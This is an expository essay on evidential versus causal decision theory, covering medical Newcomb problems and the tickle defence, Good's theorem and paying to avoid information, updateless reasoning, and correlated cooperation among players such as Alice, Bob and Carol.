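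Nora has read both studies and doesn't know whether she has the gene. If she applies EDT in the simplest way, she compares 74 per cent with 27 per cent and doesn't chew. A causal decision theorist in her place would put the probability of having the gene at one half whether or not she chews. Her probability of dying would then be 0.485 if she chews and 0.55 if she doesn't, so she would chew.

Almost everyone agrees with the causal decision theorist that Nora should chew gum. She has had her genes since conception, so by abstaining she would only give up some protection. A friend who heard that she had taken up gum might be alarmed about her genes, but abstaining to prevent that alarm wouldn't change them.

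Such examples are called *medical Newcomb problems*, after a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if he expected the player to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. People's intuitions about this problem differ, so critics of EDT like to use the medical cases, where hardly anyone wants to follow the naive evidential advice. If EDT is wrong about gum, it may be wrong about cooperating with a similar player for the same reason.

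### The tickle defence

The usual reply on behalf of EDT is that Nora has ignored evidence she already has. The gene has to make people chew somehow, and the obvious way is by making them want to. Suppose that 90 per cent of carriers have a craving for gum, compared with 10 per cent of non-carriers. People with the craving chew with probability 0.9 and people without it with probability 0.1, whether or not they have the gene. (These figures produce the 82 and 18 per cent above.)

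Now Nora asks herself whether she has the craving and finds that she does. This bad news should raise her probability that she has the gene from 0.5 to 0.9, but she gets it before she decides whether to chew. Among people with the craving, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to chew, so her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. In Reichenbach's terms, the craving screens off her act from the gene. Her probability of dying is 0.81 if she chews and 0.90 if she doesn't. If she had found no craving, the figures would have been 0.16 and 0.20. Either way, EDT now recommends chewing.

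This is called the *tickle defence*, after a version of Newcomb's problem in which the player feels a tickle in her left little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Most motives are harder to identify than a tickle, but the philosopher Ellery Eells argued in 1982 that a rational agent doesn't need a distinctive feeling. His central assumption, quoted in Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023), is that a common cause can get a rational person to act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A complete description of her beliefs and desires, which philosophers call a *metatickle*, would then serve the same purpose as the tickle.

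Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out the argument in probabilities. Let T be the description of Nora's beliefs and desires. If the gene can affect her choice only through these, then

P(chew | T, gene) = P(chew | T, no gene)

Independence holds in both directions, so it is also true that

P(gene | T, chew) = P(gene | T, don't chew)

If Nora knows T, she can disregard what her choice would indicate about the gene, and is left with the protective effect of chewing.

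Eells's original defence also assumed that the common cause makes its effects independent, as Reichenbach's principle requires, but some causes may not. Suppose that the gene occasionally releases a burst of a hormone that both damages the throat and produces the craving. Then even among carriers, those who chew have more damaged throats, so Nora could know that she had the gene and still learn something bad from her choice. *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (Eells and Sober 1986) defends EDT without assuming this independence, arguing that the theory needs a premise about rational deliberation, not about the nature of causes. The hormone case shows why that could be enough. If the hormone influences Nora's choice only through the craving, then once she has noticed the craving, she learns nothing more about the hormone from her choice.

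In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed rests the defence on two premises. The first is that the cause works only through the agent's present beliefs and desires. The second is that she knows enough about these that she learns nothing new from her act. Critics have challenged both premises.

### Motives that go unnoticed

Suppose Nora is only 80 per cent sure that she has the craving, and thinks that it affects her choices as it affects other people's. Her choice is then further evidence about the craving, and so about the gene. She puts her probability of dying at 0.79 if she chews and 0.41 if she abstains, so she should again abstain according to EDT. EDT would favour chewing only if she were more than about 98 per cent sure of the craving, because the gene raises her risk by more than 80 percentage points while chewing lowers it by 10 at most.

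EDT also doesn't require her to know her own desires. The blog post *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, points out that an agent can reliably choose what is best by her own beliefs and desires with no knowledge of what they are. According to many psychological theories, people often act on desires they don't know about.

Oesterheld gives a reply that doesn't depend on good introspection. The people in the study presumably didn't know gum protects against abscesses and chewed because they felt like it. Nora, however, has read the research and is applying a decision theory to it. If she abstains because the theory recommends it, she learns little about what the gene would have made her do otherwise. Similarly, someone who sees wet grass and knows the sprinkler has been on has no reason to think it has also rained.

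Ahmed turns a similar thought into a proof by contradiction. Suppose that under EDT Nora should abstain because chewing would be bad news, and that she knows this would be her only reason for abstaining. Then she would learn from abstaining that she follows EDT, but nothing about her genes. Chewing would therefore not be bad news, which contradicts the supposition.

*Realistic Newcomb Problems* answers with a case in which the agent can't know whether her act is bad news. Imagine a gene that causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and have cancer than avoid both. Smoking itself is harmless. All carriers smoke, which is rational given what they want. You don't have the gene and have only a mild desire to smoke, but you don't know either fact. If you refrain, you can conclude that you don't have the gene, so EDT recommends refraining, while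 CDT recommends smoking. *Realistic Newcomb Problems* describes the case as probably coherent, but not certainly.

*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post on an online forum, makes the ignorance explicit with an example about robots. Half of the robots enjoy smoking and would gain 10 units from it, while the other half would lose one unit. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every robot that enjoys smoking, whether or not it smokes, and a destroyed robot loses 100 units. Each robot uses its preferences to make decisions, but the part of it that forms beliefs has no access to them, so the robot can learn what it likes only from what it does.

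Suppose robots smoke by accident one time in a thousand, and those that enjoy smoking follow EDT. The robots that enjoy it smoke only about 1.5 times in a thousand. Of the robots that smoke, 60 per cent are then on the hunter's list, compared with 50 per cent of the others. The ten extra percentage points of risk of losing 100 units exactly cancel the pleasure of smoking. So the robots that enjoy smoking give up nearly all of it, and the hunter destroys every one of them anyway. If they followed CDT, they would still be destroyed, but they would have smoked. The post adds that updateless reasoning would not help, because the robots have no useful earlier state of ignorance to go back to.

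One commenter on the post faults the robot's calculation because the robot estimates how likely it is to enjoy smoking, as if it didn't know, but then values the outcomes as a robot that does enjoy it. If it averaged over both sets of preferences throughout, robots that enjoy smoking and robots that don't would reach the same answer, and their choices would not be evidence of which kind they are. The same criticism applies to the smoker with the mild desire, because she relies on knowing her desire is mild when she weighs smoking against cancer.

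The commenter also constructs a case in which a CDT robot does worse because of this kind of ignorance. A robot that enjoys smoking now gains 10 units by smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, and loses 90 if he isn't. Abstaining is worth nothing either way. A CDT robot that gives itself an even chance of being on the list expects to lose 40 units by smoking, so it abstains. But it is on the list, so smoking would have gained it 10. Another commenter defends the robot's caution as the right response to what it knows. So it's unclear that these cases count against EDT in particular, and *Smoking Lesion Steelman* concedes that the robots are badly designed.

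An evidential decision theorist could also accept the advice that critics find absurd. According to the post *Did EDT get it right all along?*, someone who notices the tickle loses her "evidential power", meaning she can no longer learn about her health from her choice. Until she notices it, she should use that power. On this view, Nora should abstain if she can't tell whether she has the craving.

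### Causes that act on the deliberation itself

A gene might also influence people other than through their desires. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to actual smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent then controls only whether she *tries* to smoke. Trying is no evidence of the gene, so under EDT she should try. *Standard and non-standard newcomb problems* (1987) similarly distinguishes predictors who are right because they foresee the choice from those who are right because they interfere with it. A gene that influences choices is like the second kind of predictor, and on that paper's analysis CDT and EDT disagree only about the first kind.

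Other causes could influence how a person reasons. If carriers of the gene found causal arguments more convincing, Nora could know every craving she has and still get evidence about her genes from the conclusion she reaches. Eells set this possibility aside. Khan quotes him as saying that the agent believes whatever made her rational, such as her training and genetic make-up, will have an "overwhelming" influence on her decision rule, so the common cause won't noticeably affect it. That is plausible for a gene that causes abscesses, but it is an assumption about the case.

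Some defenders hope that deliberation will reveal whatever introspection misses. Nora makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about her motives, and then reconsiders. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, similarly thought that an agent should judge her options by the beliefs and desires she has at the *end* of deliberation, because those are the ones she acts on. Huttegger objects that neither Eells nor Jeffrey properly explains how she reaches that point. Brian Skyrms supplied a mechanism. In his model, an agent has a probability for each act she might end up choosing. As she leans toward an act, she revises her beliefs about the world, recalculates which act is better, and shifts toward that one. A player in Newcomb's problem who leans toward one box becomes more confident that the million is there, and so begins to prefer taking both.

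Skyrms finds that this process doesn't reliably bring EDT into line with CDT. Huttegger changes one of its assumptions and finds that the two theories then agree in Newcomb's problem, except for agents who expect not to be fully effective in carrying out their choices. Khan extends Huttegger's model to a story in which Death predicts where a traveller will flee, and finds that agreement there depends on further, questionable assumptions.

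*Realistic Newcomb Problems* raises a simpler difficulty. If Nora is only leaning toward gum, actually chewing it would still be further bad news. Chewing would be no news once she was certain she would do it, but by then she would have made up her mind, so there seems to be no moment when she has both the information and a decision left to make.

### What introspection leaves open

Eells also applied his defence to Newcomb's problem, and concluded that an evidential decision theorist should take both boxes. He argued that the predictor must be relying on something in the player's make-up, which can affect a rational player's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she already knows those, she learns nothing about the million from her choice. By the same reasoning, if Rose knew her own beliefs and desires, her C would be zero and she would keep her cap.

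Ahmed accepts the tickle defence for medical cases but doesn't think it covers the prisoner's dilemma between similar players, which he considers a realistic case where EDT and CDT disagree. Yudkowsky also wants a theory that recommends chewing the gum and taking one box, but he complains that nobody has given a principled reason for using the tickle defence in one case and not the other.

One possible reason is that Rose and Bill can be alike both in temperament and in how they reason. Rose can learn by introspection that she is generous or in a good mood, but, like Dana in the donation game, she can't learn that way what she will conclude.

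To see how much each kind of similarity contributes, suppose that Rose and Bill have the same temperament, which is equally likely to be generous or guarded. They are also working through the same argument, which is equally likely to favor cooperating or defecting. Each of them independently follows the argument with probability 0.6 and otherwise follows temperament, which leads generous people to give and guarded people to keep. Rose's C then depends on what she knows:

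| What Rose knows | C |
|---|---|
| Neither her temperament nor the argument's result | 0.52 |
| Her temperament | 0.43 |
| Her temperament, and that she will follow the argument | 0.60 |
| Her temperament and the argument's result | 0 |

Suppose Rose discovers that she is generous. Bill then cooperates with probability 0.83 if she cooperates and 0.40 if she doesn't. Her C falls but stays above the threshold of one third, so by EDT she should still give away her cap. Introspection can also raise C. If Rose notices that the argument, not her mood, will decide her choice, that choice becomes a better sign of what the argument has led Bill to do. If she noticed instead that her mood would decide it, her choice would tell her nothing about him.

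The shared argument isn't always enough to justify cooperating. If each player follows it with probability 0.4, C is still 0.52 before Rose knows her temperament, but it falls to 0.25 once she does, and then she should defect. In general, if each player follows the argument with probability w, C is w/(2 − w) once Rose knows her temperament. With the caps, w has to be above one half for her to cooperate. In the donation game, where the threshold was 0.13, w has to be only about 0.23 for Dana. So a player who knows herself well can still have an evidential reason to cooperate if she and the others decide by shared reasoning often enough, and how often that is depends on the stakes.

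The last row of the table is harder for the cooperator. Suppose Rose finishes the argument and finds that it favors cooperating, but hasn't yet handed over her cap. She now knows what led Bill to his choice, so her C is zero, and by EDT she should keep the cap after all. This is Jeffrey's point about final beliefs, and it seems to lead to defection, as Eells's argument did.

But if Rose reasons that "the argument favors cooperating, so I can safely defect," Bill may reason the same way. In the extreme case, Bill is an exact copy of Rose, so his deliberation must end as hers does. Rose is 95 per cent sure that she will cooperate, and therefore 95 per cent sure that he will. If she treats that figure as fixed, she expects $2.85 from defecting and $1.85 from cooperating. But if she defects, he defects too and she gets nothing, whereas if she cooperates, he does too and she gets $2. Her confidence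 was about where both deliberations would end, so if she changes her mind, she can no longer use it to predict what he will do. The difficulty that *Realistic Newcomb Problems* raises for Nora favors cooperation here, because Rose's C is 1 as long as she still has a decision to make.

This holds only for reasoning that the players share. If Bill stops when he finishes the argument and Rose takes one more step, her last step is no evidence about him, so she can defect under EDT.

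Nora's case differs because the gene, unlike a copy of her, doesn't repeat her reasoning. It gave her a craving, which she can discover before she deliberates, and the conclusion she then reaches doesn't otherwise depend on the gene. So an evidential decision theorist can consistently chew gum and cooperate with a copy of herself.

But if the gene worked by making carriers find causal arguments convincing, Nora's conclusion would be evidence about whether she has it, just as Rose's is evidence about Bill's, and EDT would recommend that she abstain. Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, would still recommend chewing, as FDT recommends smoking in the lesion example. An evidential decision theorist who cooperates with Bill because her conclusion is evidence about his also has to give up gum when her conclusion is evidence about her genes.

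## The postal worker and the circle: learning what others chose

Rose's temperament and Nora's craving are facts about the deciders themselves. A player may also get information about what the other players have chosen or are about to choose. Such information can remove a correlation even among people who reason in exactly the same way.

### A forecast at the post office

In a story by Oesterheld, Dana has decided to cooperate in the donation game and is posting a card with a large C on it. The postal worker reads the card and tells her a secret. He and his colleagues have handled the replies to these games for years and used to bet on them. Their predictions are now nearly perfect, even for newcomers whose choices don't correlate with those of past players. Lately they have also been telling every player what the others will do. He tells Dana that 18 of the other 19 players in her game will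 defect and one will cooperate, then hands back her card and a pen.

If Dana believes him, she expects $2 from cooperating and $7 from defecting. She expects about one other cooperator whichever letter she sends, so her C is close to 0, and EDT now recommends defecting, as CDT does. A little doubt about his honesty doesn't change this. Suppose her C would be 0.8 if he had made the forecast up. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that he did, her overall C is 0.08, below the 0.13 needed to justify cooperating under EDT. At 20%, it is 0.16, so EDT recommends cooperating.

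On the way home, Dana may realize that every other player had the same conversation, heard that almost everyone would defect, and so defected. She would also have defected if the postal worker had said that all 19 others would cooperate, because she would have expected $43 from defecting and $38 from cooperating. The information benefits any one player, since it lets her gain an extra $5. But when all twenty have it, nearly all of them defect, and they end up with about $5 each instead of $38. Dana's choice can be good evidence about the others' choices only while she has no better evidence about them. Oesterheld summarizes this as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase of Paul Almond's.

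### How many observations it takes

The postal worker's case is extreme because he is almost certain. Suppose instead that Dana has watched a few people play in earlier games. She regards herself and everyone else as random draws from one population. Before watching anyone, she considered every possible share of cooperators in that population, from 0 to 1, equally likely.

If she has seen n players and k of them cooperated, the probability that the next one cooperates is (k + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. Her own choice then counts as one more observation:

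P(another player cooperates | Dana cooperates) = (k + 2)/(n + 3)

P(another player cooperates | Dana defects) = (k + 1)/(n + 3)

The difference is C = 1/(n + 3). In the donation game, cooperating beats defecting by 38 × C − 5 dollars:

| Players watched | C | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | $7.67 |
| 1 | 0.25 | $4.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | $2.60 |
| 3 | 0.17 | $1.33 |
| 4 | 0.14 | $0.43 |
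| 5 | 0.125 | −$0.25 |
| 10 | 0.08 | −$2.08 |

So by EDT, Dana should still cooperate after four observations but not after five. What she saw doesn't matter, because k cancels out. Seeing four cooperators would make her much more optimistic than seeing four defectors, but either would weaken her own choice as evidence by the same amount. Rose, with her threshold of one third, would be indifferent before watching anyone and would keep her cap after a single observation.

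The limit is lower if the people Dana watches are in her own game. After four observations, her choice is evidence about only the 15 remaining replies, and 15 × 2 × 0.14 is about $4.29, less than the $5 she would give up, so she should stop cooperating at the fourth observation.

A different starting opinion would not change these figures much. If Dana begins by thinking that nearly everyone chooses alike, her C starts near 1 but falls faster. With any beta distribution, the usual kind of prior for such problems, C stays below 1/(n + 1), so she should defect after seven observations at the latest. The result also assumes that her choice is no better evidence about another player than a stranger's choice would be, and dropping that assumption could change it. If three of the other players were exact copies of Dana who had watched the same games, she should still cooperate, however many strangers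 she had seen.

### Committing before the news arrives

Dana would have done better to decide before she reached the counter. Oesterheld explains why with a puzzle called *counterfactual mugging*. A perfectly reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the player for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails.

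Before the toss, a player who can bind herself to pay should do so, because the commitment is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

But if she made no commitment and the coin has landed tails, the $10,000 is out of reach and paying would only lose her $100, so she should refuse according to both EDT and CDT. Commitment is the remedy both for this harmful information about a coin and for the harmful information about other people at the post office. If Dana and the others all bind themselves to cooperate whatever the postal worker says, a pessimistic forecast can no longer be self-fulfilling.

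If Dana has bound herself to cooperate and then hears that 18 others will defect, she still sends her C and gets $2 instead of $7. Whether the commitment is worthwhile depends on how strongly it indicates that the others have made it too. If the C between commitments is 0.5, she can expect $14 more from committing to cooperate than from committing to defect. If it is below 0.13, she should commit to defect.

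Causal decision theorists sometimes have reason to commit too. Oesterheld imagines Omega telling Dana that it will copy her overnight and have the copies play the donation game the next day for a thousand times the usual stakes. Omega also leaves her a book on self-hypnosis. If Dana follows CDT, she should read the book, because changing herself tonight will cause all the copies to cooperate tomorrow. Each will then get $38,000 rather than $5,000. If Omega had already made the copies, she would have no such reason. A comment on the post *can you control the past* makes the general point that "son-of-CDT", the decision theory a causal decision theorist would adopt if she could rewrite her own, still neglects correlations that existed before the rewriting.

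Nobody can prepare a separate commitment for every awkward conversation at a post office. Updateless decision theory offers a simpler, general rule: in any situation, do what you would have committed to before you learned that you were in it. An updateless person still responds to what she learns. If she bites into an apple and it tastes foul, she throws it away, because that is what she would have planned to do with a foul apple. Her choices differ from those of someone who follows ordinary EDT only in unusual cases such as counterfactual mugging.

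*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes UDT in the same way and sketches a proof that an agent who follows it would never want to change its own decision procedure. A policy may include acts that alter the agent itself, but for every such policy there is another that produces the same outward behavior without the alterations. If payoffs depend only on outward behavior, the agent gains nothing by altering itself. EDT and CDT lack this property, since people who follow them can wish they had been able to bind themselves.

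Demski and colleagues find the proof unsatisfying because it lets the agent choose its whole policy in one calculation too large for any realistic agent. An agent that instead decides each act separately may choose acts that work badly together. Suppose it must press a button twice, choosing green or red each time, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. If each time it expects to press red the other time, it will press red both times and get $5 instead of $10. The proof works for agents of this kind only on the assumption that they avoid such traps.

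A player who has already lost the coin toss may ask why any of this should matter to her. She made no commitment, and the fact that she would have liked to make one doesn't bring back the $10,000. Oesterheld's answer is that someone who had reasoned correctly from the start would already have resolved to be updateless about everything she later learned, so the need to pay would not come as a surprise. This is a good reason to make the resolution today. It is less clearly a reason for someone who never made it to hand over the $100, and Oesterheld grants that the justifications that don't rest on precommitment are more complicated and less well established. (The calculator bet, discussed below, gives impartial people a separate reason not to update.)

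### Paying not to know

If Dana can't commit herself, she can still refuse to hear the forecast. Suppose the other players have the same option and are certain to choose as she does. She then gets $38 if she doesn't hear the forecast and $5 if she does, so she should be willing to pay up to $33 to avoid hearing it.

This conflicts with a well-known theorem. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information can't make a rational person worse off in expectation. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, illustrate this with a horse race in which a $1 bet at even odds has a 50 per cent chance of winning, so you gain nothing on average whether or not you bet. A free tip that is right 80 per cent of the time lets you bet only when the tipster forecasts a win, for an average gain of 30 cents. If the tip were worthless, you could ignore it and lose nothing. The proof generalizes this by showing that choosing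 the best act separately for each thing you might learn is at least as good on average as choosing one act for all of them. But the theorem assumes, as *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes, that the state of the world is independent of what you do, and that assumption fails at the post office.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version of Newcomb's problem where EDT recommends paying to avoid information. The experimenters will tell the player what is in the opaque box unless she gives them $1. If she knows the contents, she will take both boxes under EDT, because her choice can no longer be evidence about them. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so she can expect $1,000. If she pays, she won't know the contents and will take only the opaque box, which almost certainly holds $1 million.

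One reply is that people who follow CDT should sometimes decline free information too. Schwarz gives cases of this in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*. In one, a psychologist has put a dollar in whichever of two boxes she expects you to take when you have no evidence favoring either. A friend who saw her do it offers you a note saying where the dollar is, and you think the note is 90 per cent reliable. If you don't read it, you will take the box she expected and get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents.

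Ahmed and Salow go further and argue that Good's theorem was never the platitude it seems to be. One of their counterexamples involves neither predictors nor correlated players. You glance at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and you can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 52, you learn that it is at 51, 52 or 53. Two of these are odd, so you come to favor odd, which is wrong. The same happens at every other position. If bets on odd and on even each cost 60 cents and pay a dollar, a glance leads you to buy the losing one. (This relies on the disputed view that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what it is.)

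They propose a safer principle: make your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so without giving anything up. Choosing the same act for every answer counts as one way of doing this. Suppose a machine at the post office read the forecast and posted whichever card Dana had specified for that forecast. She could specify a C for every forecast, so in her own view she would lose nothing by using the machine. At the counter, hearing the forecast hurts her because she will then no longer choose the card she would have specified beforehand.

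Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives a game where this weakness is expensive. The player sees how a fair coin lands and then announces "up" or "down". A predictor, who hasn't seen the coin but has foreseen the player's plan, then guesses how it landed. The player's payoffs are:

| Coin and announcement | Predictor guesses correctly | Predictor guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
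| **Heads, up** | 40 | 400 |
| **Heads, down** | 0 | 0 |
| **Tails, up** | 28 | 40 |
| **Tails, down** | 44 | 0 |

On heads, everyone should say "up". On tails, an evidential decision theorist reasons that if she says "up", the predictor will have foreseen that she always says it. He will then have to guess at random, and she will get 34 on average. If she says "down", he will have foreseen that too and will guess tails, and she will get 44. So she says "down", which means her announcements always reveal how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over many games. Someone who says "up" every time averages 127, and at least one version of CDT recommends doing so.

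Weatherson uses this game against the argument that EDT must be right because evidentialists end up richer in Newcomb's problem. He doesn't consider it a refutation of EDT. Changing the payoff of 400 to anything under 60 would make evidentialists richer in this game too, although that number doesn't affect what either theory recommends on tails. Ian Wells made a similar point with an earlier case, in which an evidential decision theorist pays to restrict her own later choice and ends up poorer than a causal decision theorist. Ahmed objected that the two have different beliefs about what they will do later and so don't face the same problem. Weatherson replies that this is equally true in Newcomb's problem, where evidentialists expect a full box and causalists an empty one. In his own game, the player has the same beliefs on tails whichever theory she follows.

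Isaacs and Levinstein think a different case is more damaging. When the player pays not to know what is in the box, she at least protects herself from a later choice that she now regards as a mistake. In their main example, nothing depends on any later choice. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin and will torture John if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, he sees a light, red for tails and green for heads, that matches the coin with probability 0.9. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any light in a later round red too. The kidnappers erase his memory between rounds, so he never knows which round it is, but he is certain that he always makes the same choice when he sees red.

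If John sees red and doesn't pay, he should be 90 per cent sure that the coin landed tails. If he is someone who pays, he should be less sure, because he may have rigged the red light himself. How much less depends on disputed questions about uncertainty over one's place in time, which Isaacs and Levinstein avoid by making one light bright and the other dim, in random order. With a payer's rigging, a light of given brightness is red with probability 0.945 after tails and 0.145 after heads, compared with 0.9 and 0.1 without it. A payer who sees red should therefore be only 86.7 per cent sure of tails. John cares far more about torture than about a dollar, so EDT recommends paying. Yet the kidnappers torture payers exactly as often as everyone else. Payers see more red lights, and each one is weaker evidence that the coin landed tails.

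The tickle defence doesn't help, because the correlation is between John's choices in the two rounds, and no craving screens it off. Isaacs and Levinstein consider other ways out. One is *ratifiability*, the requirement that an act still look best once the agent has decided on it. This would probably change the verdict, but they distrust the requirement because in some problems no act satisfies it. Another is to hold that when John sees red, he learns only that a red light appears at some point. His probability of torture is then 84 per cent whether he pays or not. But this view isn't popular, and it doesn't help when the lights differ in brightness. Ahmed would accuse a theory of behaving like an ostrich only if it recommended changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that EDT doesn't recommend that, but they think paying is foolish whatever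 one calls it.

The example is less of a problem for updateless EDT. Before any light flashes, the probability of torture is one half whatever John's policy is, so a policy of paying only costs him money. An updateless player also doesn't need to pay to avoid seeing inside the box in Newcomb's problem, since she takes one box even when she can see inside it. If the predictor makes a mistake and she sees that the box is empty, she still has to leave the $1,000 behind. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) shows that memory loss causes similar trouble. It constructs a series of bets that an evidential decision theorist will accept even though together they guarantee a loss. The trouble again arises because a decision made with some information is evidence about decisions made with different information.

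### Alice, Bob and Carol

At the post office, all the players had the same kind of information about each other. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden considers players who each learn about a different person. Alice, Bob and Carol sit in a circle, and each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person has paid, except that a randomly chosen player goes first and gets a random report. Alice already has good evidence about Carol, who is on her right, so her own choice tells her little more about Carol. She has heard nothing about Bob, who is on her left, so her choice is still evidence about his.

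In that game, Bob also sees what Alice does and might respond to it. To exclude such responses, Finnveden turns to a game where nobody observes or predicts anybody else's choice. Each player now has two buttons, each of which costs $1 and sends $3 to one of the other two players. He stipulates what they believe:

- Alice has an influence of 0.5 on Bob and none on Carol.
- Bob has an influence of 0.5 on Carol and none on Alice.
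- Carol has an influence of 0.5 on Alice and none on Bob.

Alice's influence on Bob is C calculated from Alice's beliefs, for any act of hers and the corresponding act of his. It doesn't imply that her act causes his. Because the players have different beliefs, Alice's influence on Bob can differ from Bob's influence on Alice. The players could have reached such beliefs if Alice had earlier evidence about Carol, Bob about Alice, and Carol about Bob.

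It might seem that Alice should send money to Bob, since he is the one she can influence. But then she has to consider what the corresponding act would be for him. If Alice pays the person she influences, that is evidence that Bob pays the person he influences, who is Carol. Alice has spent a dollar and gets nothing for it. If she instead pays Carol, who influences her, that is evidence that Bob pays the person who influences him, who is Alice. She expects

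0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

Bob and Carol can reason the same way. If all three act on this reasoning, each pays $1 and receives $3. They would be just as well off if each paid the person they influence, but none of them would have an evidential reason to do so.

So an evidential decision theorist should help those who have influence over her, regardless of how much influence she has over them. Carol has influence over Alice because Carol doesn't already have evidence about Alice's choice. Bob does have such evidence, so he has no influence over Alice and she has no reason to help him, even though any gain she can hope for depends on what he does.

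The arrangement works only because Carol can influence Alice, which closes the circle. If she couldn't, Carol would have no reason to pay anyone. Bob was going to pay Alice because that would be a sign that Carol pays him, so he would lose his reason too, and then Alice would lose hers. Finnveden thinks such cooperation requires a circle of people who can each influence the next, or an infinite line of them. He compares it to a market where everyone must settle their debts before leaving. Nobody can only buy, but Alice can sell to Carol and buy from Bob.

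### Which evidence is worth buying

Finnveden then lets the players investigate how much influence they have. Three more buttons cost 10 cents each. Button *a* reveals whether Alice's influence on Bob is really 1 or 0, which are equally likely. Button *b* does the same for Bob's influence on Carol, and button *c* for Carol's influence on Alice. The three answers are independent, and each player commits in advance to a complete policy. Alice's expected results are:

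| Alice's policy | Paid to Carol | Paid for evidence | Received from Bob | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay Carol without investigating | $1.00 | $0 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| Press *a*; pay Carol if Alice can influence Bob | $0.50 | $0.10 | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Press *c*; pay Carol if Carol can influence Alice | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.50 | $0.90 |

Alice does worse if she checks whether she can influence Bob and pays only if she can, even though this avoids wasting her dollar. If she adopts that policy, the corresponding policy for Bob is to press *b* and pay Alice only if he can influence Carol. Alice then gains only if she can influence Bob *and* he can influence Carol, which has a probability of one quarter. Her receipts were larger than her costs, so halving both leaves her with less.

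If Alice presses *c*, Bob's corresponding policy is to press *a* and pay her only if she can influence him. This doesn't reduce what she receives, because Bob finds out and pays whenever she can influence him, and her policy makes no difference to his when she can't. So Alice should find out who can influence her and leave it to Bob to find out whether she can influence him.

Finnveden calls this conclusion "quite wild" and says he is still puzzled by it. He takes some comfort from symmetrical cases, where the result is closer to common sense. Suppose Alice and Bob play a prisoner's dilemma in which each can pay $1 to send the other $3, and both can press a button to learn whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. At 0.5, paying gains each of them 50 cents in expectation, and at 0.1 it loses each of them 70 cents. If the probability that their influence is 0.5 is 80%, paying without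 investigating is worth 26 cents, while investigating and paying only if the influence is high is worth 40 cents minus the cost of pressing the button. They should therefore investigate if pressing it costs less than 14 cents.

Players with correlated choices should pay for the information these buttons give but pay to avoid the information in the postal worker's case, because the two kinds of information affect C differently on average. Button *a* changes Alice's influence from 0.5 to either 1 or 0 with equal probability, so its average stays at 0.5. When Dana watches an earlier player, her C falls whatever she sees. Learning whether people decide alike can therefore help players target their cooperation better, but learning what others decide reduces the correlation that cooperation depends on.

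Finnveden proves that evidence of the first sort leaves influence unchanged on average, provided that nobody's observations correlate with anybody else's choice. This condition excludes the postal worker's forecasts. Alice must also leave her own choice out of the evidence. If she included it, her choice would be a settled fact, so she would always judge Carol's influence over her to be zero and would never find a reason to help anyone.

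In real life, pressing such a button could mean looking up which of several decision procedures Bob uses, if Alice is unsure. She could also know everything about both procedures but be unsure how to work out C from that knowledge. Finnveden thinks the same reasoning might apply there, but he warns that uncertainty about logic or philosophy is hard to express in ordinary probabilities. There may not even be a fact that would settle the question, as Dana and Dennis found.

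### The successor an evidential decision theorist would choose

This suggests that an evidential decision theorist who could redesign herself would stop updating on what others choose. Oesterheld draws that conclusion and says she would in essence switch to UDT. Finnveden argues that she would instead switch to what he calls "son-of-EDT".

In his example, Alice and Bob each build a machine to play a prisoner's dilemma against the other's, where either machine can pay $1 to send the other's owner $10. Each builder can choose a machine that always defects or one that follows updateless EDT using its builder's original beliefs. Two updateless machines would almost certainly make the same choice. But Alice believes her choice of machine is no evidence about what Bob builds or what his machine does. She thinks he is equally likely to build either kind, and neither of them will see what the other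 has built.

If Alice builds the updateless machine, it will compare cooperating with defecting. If it cooperates, there is a 50 per cent chance that Bob's machine is also updateless and cooperates, so Alice can expect 0.5 × $10 − $1 = $4. If it defects, she can expect about nothing. So it will cooperate. But when Alice chooses what to build, Bob's machine is equally likely to cooperate whatever she does. She would only lose a dollar by building a cooperator, so according to EDT she should build the defector.

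Both calculations use Alice's original beliefs rather than updated ones, but they evaluate different choices. UDT selects the act *by the machine* that would be the best news, and the machine's act is correlated with that of Bob's machine. Alice selects the *machine* whose choice would be the best news, and her choice of machine is correlated with nothing. She wants a successor that cooperates with the people her own choice was correlated with and ignores correlations it acquires later. She would also want it to gather evidence about who could influence her when she built it, just as she herself pressed button *c*.

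Like son-of-CDT, son-of-EDT therefore preserves what its parent cared about when the parent made the change. A causal decision theorist builds a successor that cooperates only where building it causes others to cooperate, while an evidential decision theorist builds one that cooperates where building it is evidence that others will.

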